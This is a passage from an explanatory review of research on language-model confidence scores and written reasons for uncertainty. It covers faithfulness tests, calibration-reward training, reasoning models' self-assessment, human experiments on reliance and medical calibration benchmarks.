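Scores were higher in two further tests on HealthVer. With three pieces of evidence instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 with plain prompting and 0.13 with CLUE and steering. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 0.12 with plain prompting and 0.18 with CLUE and steering. Explanations from plain prompting are not always misleading, and CLUE's advantage was only 0.05 and 0.06.

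### Whether mentioning a word is a fair test

The test could underrate a good explanation. If two trials disagree about vitamin D, an accurate explanation of the model's doubt would describe the disagreement. It probably wouldn't mention a stray adjective, even one that changed the entropy by making a sentence odd. Nobody knows what score a perfectly faithful explanation would get, so it is hard to tell how good an explanation that scores 0.1 is.

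The test could also overrate a bad explanation. It uses the absolute change in entropy, so an explanation gets full credit for saying that a word increased the model's confidence when the word reduced it. An explanation may also get credit for mentioning a word only because it quotes a phrase containing that word.

A more direct test would remove the evidence given as the reason for the uncertainty. If the stated reason is that the second trial contradicts the first, removing the second trial should lower the entropy more than removing an irrelevant passage of the same length. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a similar test by Javadov and colleagues for models that process both images and text. They compared a model's stated dependence on one type of input with how its behaviour changed when they removed or restored that input.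 The 2026 paper extends this test to medical data, including claims about how much a missing test result would help.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on CLUE, argues that no single measure of explanation quality is enough for all uses. It also examines how reliable existing faithfulness tests are for models' written reasoning.

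### What 12 raters preferred

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 native English speakers, recruited online, to rank explanations from Qwen. Each person saw ten claims and ranked three explanations for each, one from plain prompting and one from each version of CLUE. The study used 40 claims, and three people ranked the explanations for each.

CLUE's explanations ranked first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for avoiding repetition and irrelevant details, and 68% for overall quality. These figures appear to combine the two versions of CLUE. If so, raters choosing at random would have ranked one of them first about 67% of the time, so the result for overall quality is about what chance would produce, and the other two are only modestly above it.

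The raters also agreed little with one another. For overall quality, Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.002 to 0.158 across the four groups of claims.

Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off between faithfulness and perceived quality, but the ratings hardly support it. Steering gave the higher faithfulness scores, while raters ranked the prompt-only version slightly higher for overall quality, with an average rank of 1.908 against 1.925. Over 120 rankings, that is a total difference of two places. Raters also preferred the steered version for helpfulness. A trade-off is still plausible, since a text that sticks to fragments such as "D" will read less smoothly.

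The ratings measure what readers thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped anyone judge a claim correctly. CLUE also covers only one source of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be unsure because the evidence is insufficient, because it lacks knowledge, or because the evidence contradicts what it learned in training. In the antibiotic case, CLUE could point out that two guidelines disagree, but it has no step for detecting that the question omits the patient's pregnancy status.

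### Prompting for reasons

A simpler approach is to ask the model for its reasons. Many confidence prompts tell the model not to give any. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, told models to rate their earlier answers with "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION". *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to reason about their uncertainty, but its prompt asks for a single estimate of total uncertainty without distinguishing the sources.

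Asking a model to say more about its uncertainty doesn't ensure that its words match its behaviour. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared hedges such as "probably" with how much a model's repeated answers varied. Ordinary answers scored close to 0.5 for faithfulness, the worst-case baseline, and prompting for hedges helped only a little. Fine-tuning the model to match its hedges to this variation worked better. The comparison measures faithfulness in Liang and colleagues' sense, agreement between two signals of uncertainty, but doesn't test any stated reason for the doubt.

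Models are also poor judges of their own explanations. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked three GPT models to explain their answers and rate their confidence in the explanations. The ratings were mostly high and unreliable. Consistency was a better sign, as explanations that stayed the same when the team reworded a question or sampled the model again tended to be more faithful. To test faithfulness, they replaced words that the model had listed as important with synonyms, then checked whether the new explanation named the synonyms.

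### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to examine its doubts before it states a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Ordinary training for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

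R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right as its confidence.

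A logarithmic penalty, by contrast, can favor wrong answers. A model that accurately states 50% confidence in an answer would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. The team instructed it to include specific doubts in the analysis, including ambiguities in the question and other approaches that might lead to a different answer.

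To separate the effect of the reward from that of the analysis, the team tested each model with and without the analysis.

| Training and prompt | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets | Tokens per HotpotQA reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Ordinary reward, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Calibration reward, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
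| Calibration reward, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.09 even without a written analysis, and accuracy hardly changed. Adding the analysis lowered the ECE further, to 0.03. Part of that difference may arise because the model had always written an analysis during training, so answering without one was unfamiliar. The trained model's stated confidence ranked answers slightly less well on HotpotQA than the token probabilities of an ordinarily trained model did (AUROC 0.69 against 0.72), but it ranked them better on the other datasets.

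These results show that writing the analysis can improve the confidence score, but they don't show that the reasons in the analysis are true. The reward depends on the answer and the confidence score. A separate format reward checks only that the analysis is present.

In the experiments on mathematics, training with the calibration reward reduced the ECE to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. However, Damani and colleagues describe the written analyses as generic and often unconnected to particular steps in the solution. A model can therefore learn to give well-calibrated numbers without giving informative reasons for them.

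To get more specific analyses, the team first trained the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved slightly, to 0.08, but accuracy on other kinds of question fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Because the examples were another model's comments on the solutions, they could teach the model what a careful analysis looks like without giving it better access to the causes of its own uncertainty.

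Damani and colleagues also had the model write several analyses of the same answer and found that the stated confidence usually changed little. The reasons given could still differ each time. Their HotpotQA questions would allow a stricter check, because the team knew which paragraphs it had removed and could count how often the analysis identifies the missing information. The main results measure calibration instead. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses a similar prompt for models that learn to give several possible answers, so the same check would be useful there.

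### Asking a reasoning model to find its own flaws

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models can assess their own uncertainty without further training. The four models tested, from late 2024 and early 2025, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model. All were overconfident on difficult questions, and they often gave wrong answers confidence scores of more than 85%.

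Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. On GPQA's difficult science questions, it raised both accuracy and calibration. But on questions that the models got wrong however long they reasoned, the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, apparently because the models' confidence in their wrong answers increased. In Tao and colleagues' tests of the newer GPT-5, reasoning made stated confidence more reliable, so the effect may depend on the model and the questions.

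For every model except Gemini, Mei and colleagues then gave the model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate. They used one neutral prompt and two that told the copy to look for flaws, only one of which included the original confidence. Looking for flaws improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

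The improvement doesn't show that the copies found real flaws. An instruction to look for flaws could lower confidence in general, which improves calibration whenever a model is too confident. The StrategyQA result is consistent with this: the models were more accurate there, and the flaw-finding prompt without the original confidence slightly worsened calibration. Mei and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy, but not whether the flaws were real or had affected the original answer. A fresh copy also sees only the written reasoning, so its criticism is closer to an outside review than to a report of what caused the original doubt.

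### Whether the reasons are invented

The main objection to written explanations is that a model can generate a fluent reason after its answer and level of confidence are already set. Language models are trained on many explanations of doubt, so they can produce a plausible one for almost any question, such as that the sources disagree, the wording is vague, or the evidence is old.

The order of events makes this a serious possibility. CLUE measures entropy from the model's verdict probabilities, not from the explanation, so the explanation can only describe the measured uncertainty and can't have caused it. In Gemma, too, a confidence signal forms just after the answer, before the model reads any request for a rating. RLCR models write their analysis after the answer is fixed but before they state their confidence, so the analysis can affect only the stated confidence.

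A model's stated reason can be useful even if it played no part in producing the confidence score, because people can check the reason themselves. A doctor who reads that she didn't mention whether the patient is pregnant can see that this is true and that it matters for the prescription. A fact-checker who reads that two trials disagree can look at both.

This reply works better for users than for developers. A developer who wants to make the model more reliable needs to know what caused its uncertainty. If the model's explanation cites ambiguous questions when the real cause is a knowledge gap, she may spend weeks adding clarifying questions that don't help. Even for users, a true but irrelevant reason can distract from the real problem. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

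A developer can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input. If the model writes its analysis before its confidence score, she can also replace the analysis with one from another question. If the score stays the same, the content of the analysis probably had little influence on it. If the score changes, the text affects it, but she still has to find out whether the stated reason is the right one.

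## Experiments on how people use confidence scores and reasons for doubt

Confidence scores and written reasons for doubt help people only if they lead to better decisions. Many experiments instead measure how much people say they trust a system, which is easier to measure but may not match how they use it. For example, a doctor who gives a system a low trust rating may still accept its answers because she has no time to check them.

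People overrely on a system when they accept a wrong answer and underrely on it when they reject a right one. If a new display leads people to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, they agree with the system more often but make as many mistakes as before.

Trust ratings are also hard to interpret on their own. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed 418 people in Britain 15 skin images each, along with a classifier's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. For each case, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but they had difficulty telling the three apart. Their ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they weren't told which predictions were right.

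Before the task, five groups read different introductions to the system. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. This warning was the only part of the introductions that reliably affected the calibration of the case-by-case ratings, but the images people saw explained far more of the variation. Everyone saw the same scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment measures stated trust but not reliance.

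### Hedges without a reason

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. People read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with the model's explanation. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the answers' actual accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The reworded explanations conveyed how sure the model was but didn't give reasons for its doubt.

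An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) also measured decisions. Its 404 participants answered medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong replies. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A hedge can therefore help even when it gives no reason for the doubt, although its wording matters.

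It also matters which answers the model hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces to an AI model, which has to find them among 24 similar ones. In recorded games, the model often repeated the person's vague description and placed the wrong piece without expressing any doubt.

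The team recruited 210 people in Britain to read these conversations up to one of the model's replies. Participants judged whether the model had chosen the intended piece and decided whether to proceed, undo the move, ask the model to explain, or give a clearer instruction. They were randomly assigned to five groups:

- The first group read the original message.
- The second read the same message with a precise description of the chosen piece.
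- The third read that description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves. The researchers placed these hedges using the right answers.
- The fourth also read the description, but the hedges appeared when the model's own uncertainty exceeded a threshold.
- The fifth read the original message and could see the board.

The last column below gives the share of cases in which people accepted a right move or declined a wrong one. It combines the two acceptance rates, given that about 36% of the moves were right.

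| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and well-placed hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description alone prevented many mistakes because people could see, for example, that the model had chosen a blue piece when they had asked for a pink one. Well-placed hedges prevented more. But compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7.

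This happened because the model's reported confidence on these moves separated right from wrong placements no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Participants noticed both kinds of hedge and thought they made the model sound about equally unsure. They rated its apparent confidence at 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.7 for the description alone. A survey of how confident the model sounded would therefore not have shown that only one kind of hedge was useful.

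People who rejected every move would have decided appropriately 64% of the time, more often than three of the five groups did. This is partly because the model was wrong so often in this sample. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do next, not what they did in a live game.

Even an informative score may not improve decisions if people can't do better than the system on the doubtful cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones, as they should. But their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

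### Delegating to an AI teammate

Sometimes people have to decide whether to rely on a system before they see its answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The players formed nine teams and chose two agents as teammates for each round.

In the first part of each round, a moderator read a question aloud, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, but an active agent could answer without their review. In one game, an agent interrupted a question about a figure in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

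An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain that perfectly timed muting would have produced. In 73% of cases, teams muted an agent late, after it had already lost them points.

In the second part, teams answered a question, saw their two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent would have been right 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues report a 1.7% rate of overreliance, where a team gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one, and a 3.9% rate of underreliance, where a team with a wrong answer failed to adopt a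 right one from an agent.

The confidence scores contributed little to this success. A researcher watched recordings of the tournaments and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer.

| Reason for the revised answer | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| The agents agreed | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An agent's explanation | 4.4% |
| Confidence scores | 2.2% |
| An agent's reputation | 2.0% |
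| No clear reason | 1.5% |

Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time, though there were few such decisions. One difficulty for players who compared agents' scores was that different people had built the agents, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Agreement was a better guide but could mislead. Gor and colleagues report that teams were always right when they followed it. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams that started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong one. The largest failure came when one agent repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other gave the right answer, which teams then missed 64.5% of the time. Different models can also share wrong answers, so a second opinion from either a person or a model can reinforce a mistake.

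When agents disagreed, teams' success rate in choosing between them rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Unlike the people in the skin study, the teams could see how their agents performed as they went along.

The expert players in this observational study always saw the scores together with explanations, so the study can't show how they would have used the scores alone. The explanations gave reasons for the agents' answers and were not meant to explain the scores.

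### Explanations that raise acceptance

Explanations can persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Poelitz and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could lead people to accept more recommendations without improving their decisions more than confidence scores alone did. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people accept right recommendations but not reject wrong ones.

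The trivia tournaments suggest why. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were signs that the agent had understood the question (76% accuracy) and reasoned coherently (72%), both rated by a language model. Players' choices were easier to predict from surface features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity in meaning to the question (66%). Only one feature, how closely an explanation referred to evidence in the question, was among the top six predictors of both.

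In one case, an agent agreed with a team's answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the wording of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was correct. Teams abandoned wrong answers at a 12% higher rate when explanations cited clues. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so this difference could be partly because agents cite clues more often on questions they can answer.

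A written account of doubt that quotes the evidence could persuade people in the same way.

### Showing which part of an answer is uncertain

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful. Software can attach scores to individual words or reasoning steps, so the reader knows what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such displays with 192 Americans who didn't work in medicine. Nearly all had a university degree.

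Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web. The answers were the same for everyone, but the display differed between four groups of 48:

- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer.
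- Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Scores for reasoning steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the model was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
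| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

No display made people's answers more accurate. Shading individual words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. But agreement rose by about six points whether the model was right or wrong, so the additional correct decisions and the additional mistakes cancelled out. The increase in agreement was significant only at the 5% level in a study that measured about a dozen outcomes, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

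Shading may have increased agreement because most of the words in an answer were not red, and readers could conclude that those words were reliable. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it distracting. The shading came from token probabilities, so a red word could reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about a fact.

Showing scores for reasoning steps led participants to check less. They clicked a link in 32% of trials, compared with 56% for participants who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the questions were so hard that searching seldom helped. Checking less might cause more mistakes on questions that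 a quick search could settle.

The single score had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy either. Both the single score and the scores for reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Their confidence in the model's answers was similar in all four groups, so measuring only trust in the AI would have missed the displays' different effects on checking and agreement.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing where the doubt lies, because each display used a different kind of score. The single percentage was the model's stated confidence in its answer. For the reasoning steps, the model stated a separate score for each step, and these scores were then adjusted. The shading didn't use stated confidence. The researchers removed obvious conflicts between the displays but kept overconfident scores, to match what people would see in practice. Showing people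 which word has a poor score may not help much if the score doesn't identify errors.

### A second number instead of a reason

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) came closer to giving people a reason for doubt. They asked 272 Americans to predict from census information whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a random forest, a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees. It was right for 80% of the individuals shown. One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and another saw how accurate the model was overall and for similar individuals.

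The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar individuals by training a separate decision tree to predict when the forest would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, so a person's path through it could have shown which characteristics made a prediction doubtful. They considered displaying this path but showed only the percentage because they feared the path would overwhelm participants.

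Behzad and colleagues report that any kind of information about the model's performance improved people's predictions. The confidence score and the model's accuracy for similar individuals both helped people judge when to follow the model, and the accuracy figure seemed slightly better. Participants found out after every prediction whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn how reliable the numbers were. The researchers deliberately chose cases so that the numbers were misleadingly high for half of the model's mistakes.

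This result favours unexplained numbers. "The model is right for 60% of people like this one" may be easier to understand than "the model is 60% confident", but it still doesn't identify the characteristic that makes the case difficult.

### The same score with and without its reason

To test whether unexplained scores are a problem, an experiment has to show some people a score and others the same score with a reason for it. None of the experiments above did this. The puzzle experiment gave hedges without reasons, the medical displays used different scores, and the income study gave a second number instead of a reason.

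Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Show me the evidence*. They recruited 208 English-speaking adults online to assess eight factual claims. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from the open model Qwen 2.5 14B, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was right for four of the eight claims.

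About a third of the participants saw only the verdict and its certainty, with a one-sentence restatement below. Another third also read a CLUE-generated explanation of the certainty that described agreements and conflicts in the documents. The rest read an ordinary explanation of the verdict. The researchers lightly edited the explanations to make them similar in length and structure.

In the table, an appropriate decision means using a right verdict or choosing more research when the verdict was wrong.

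| | Certainty only | Certainty and the reason for it | Certainty and the reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 68.7% | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 55% | 57% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.80 | 3.88 |

Explaining the certainty did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The share of appropriate decisions differed by little more than one percentage point between the groups. People still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated number, and they reported using the explanations in about 60% of their decisions. The groups didn't differ in their trust in the system or their confidence in their decisions.

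The clearest effect was that people who received explanations were less likely to open all the documents, just as people in the medical experiment checked fewer sources when they saw scores for reasoning steps. This could be a benefit, since their decisions were just as good, but it could also be a risk if an explanation misrepresents a document the reader doesn't open. Some participants caught errors in the explanations by checking the documents, but the documents were short and easy to access. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

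The result counts against the claim that adding a reason generally improves decisions, but several features of the experiment limit how far it extends.

First, the certainty score was unrelated to whether a verdict was right, because the researchers balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts to separate the effect of certainty from that of correctness. People still used high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (63% against 47%), although this couldn't help them. Any explanation of the score was therefore a reason for an uninformative number. A good reason might have led people to ignore the score. The gap in use between high- and low-certainty verdicts was smaller for people who read the reasons for the score (12 points) than for those who saw only the number (21 points), but this difference was not statistically significant.

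The number may also have confused people. For the claim that a windmill could never generate the energy needed to build it, the system gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this certainty from entropy, so it was not the probability that the verdict was right. That probability would be at least 50% if the model chose the likelier of two verdicts. A participant who took the 31% literally would have concluded that the claim was probably true.

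The explanation for this claim was also hard to use. Its first point was that a document contradicted the claim, which raised the model's certainty. Its other two points were that phrases from the same document matched the claim, which lowered the model's certainty. But the document was quoting the claim to correct it. A reader who wanted to know whether windmills repay the energy invested in them learned more from the ordinary explanation, which mentioned that a windmill at a good site could do so in three years or less. One participant described the explanations of certainty as sometimes "very contradictory and confused".

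CLUE's explanations had also scored low on faithfulness. The experiment therefore tested the reasons an existing method can produce, and better ones might have had a larger effect. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

Finally, everyone could read the evidence, and people cited it as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. A reason for doubt adds less when the reader can examine the documents it came from. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot without any documents might benefit more from a reason for doubt, or might be more easily misled by it.

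### Five medical experts

The other direct comparison used the same people before and after they saw the reason. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that identifies blood cell types in microscope images. The classifier is not a language model, but its explanation, unlike a written one, consists of the parts that make up the score.

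Their system compresses an image into a short list of features, from which one component predicts the type of cell and another tries to rebuild the image. Poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from those in the training data. The uncertainty score is

U = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is one part of the input, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction, and wⱼ is its importance to the prediction, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each term in the sum is one part's contribution to the uncertainty. Displayed over the image, the terms show which regions produced the score. In one example, they highlighted the nucleus of a cell that the classifier had misidentified, whose shape was unusual for the type it had predicted.

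Five medical experts each assessed nine images. Three had correct predictions with low uncertainty, three had wrong predictions with high uncertainty, and three had wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the prediction and its score and rated how much they agreed. They then saw the explanation and reported whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

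With only the score, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. However, half of the 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty, so the score gave the experts a false reason to be confident. The figure doesn't show how many of the 12 came from cases with an accurate warning. The experts also never classified the images without the system, and might have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

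When the score was accurate, the explanations tended to raise experts' confidence in right predictions with low uncertainty and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. When the prediction was wrong but the uncertainty was low, the results were mixed, and in 4 of 15 responses the explanation increased the expert's confidence in the mistake. In all four, the experts said that the highlighted regions matched their own sources of uncertainty. An explanation can therefore reassure an expert by highlighting the same sources of uncertainty she sees, even when the prediction is wrong.

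Five people are too few to estimate how common either effect is. No group looked at the images again without an explanation, so some of the changes may have come from a second look or from being asked about confidence. The experts also did not make a new decision after seeing the explanation, so the results only cover stated confidence and can't show whether an explanation would have changed a diagnosis.

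### Letting people act on the reason

Wang and colleagues also give an example of how a reason could do more than change someone's confidence. A model for lung cancer screening wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: Yes". An oncologist who saw this breakdown said the entry was insufficient and that she would need to know how much he smoked. With the score alone, she would have had reason to be careful but would not have known which entry contributed most to the uncertainty.

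None of these experiments tested whether people who know the reason for a model's doubt choose a better remedy. Warren and colleagues gave participants only two choices, using the verdict or doing more research, so participants couldn't match a remedy to the cause of the doubt.

An experiment could test this with the matched questions from *Why Don't You Know?*. Participants would see answers with the same calibrated confidence, say 70%, and could accept an answer, request a clarification, search for evidence or pass the question to an expert, each at a stated cost. One group would see only the confidence score, a second would also see the true reason for doubt, and a third would instead see a plausible reason from a different question. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the true reason reduces the total cost of actions and mistakes. The third group's results would show how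 much harm a false reason does.

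## Confidence scores in medicine and other high-stakes uses

The experiments with people used fixed sets of answers. A hospital that wants to show its doctors confidence scores first has to check whether the scores work on the questions those doctors ask. Most of the published evidence comes from examination questions, which are easy to mark.

### Scores on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical examination questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

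| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident. Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, so the questions in some specialties may have been harder. Some of the variation is also due to chance. On 100 questions, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would typically differ from 90% by about two points.

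These figures don't measure discrimination. Given how Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy varied between specialties, stating 90% for every answer would have given it an average ECE of about 0.04, which is better than the 0.060 it achieved.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured how well nine models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, usually stated confidence above 80%, whether they were right or wrong. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability of the token for the chosen option did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

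Suppose a clinic used GPT-4o and had a doctor review every answer that scored below the best threshold. Based on the published error rates, with token probabilities she would review 28% of the answers and see 87% of the errors, and about 2% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong. With stated confidence, she would review 38% of the answers and see only 74% of the errors, and about 5% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the error rates.

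Token probabilities have limits too. The team had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither service provided token probabilities at the time. Their performance also varied with the examination. The AUROC for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was 0.71 on the American questions but 0.56 on questions from mainland China.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy, computed from the options a model chose in ten answers, performed best overall. It had its highest AUROC with Llama 3.2 3B, one of the least accurate models, whose scores were also among the worst calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (about 89% against 85%) but less well calibrated. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with worse confidence scores.

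The same conflict occurs with medical images. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a score based on the probability of the answer's label was among the best at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers for 11 of 12 models. For several of them, including the MedGemma family, it was also among the worst calibrated. The researchers therefore recommend using one score to decide when a system should abstain and another to show clinicians.

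Some scores carry no useful information. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* covers three older models that looked for fractures in X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. The researchers combined each model's answer and confidence into an estimate of the likelihood of a fracture. For all three models, these estimates were about as good as random guessing (AUROC 0.488 to 0.518).

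GPT-4o's result may partly reflect a misunderstanding about what the numbers measured. It gave high numbers with most "yes" answers and low numbers with most "no" answers, as if it were rating the chance of a fracture. The researchers treated the numbers as confidence in the answer, so they would have counted a low number with a "no" as evidence for a fracture. A doctor could make the same mistake if a display didn't label what its number measured.

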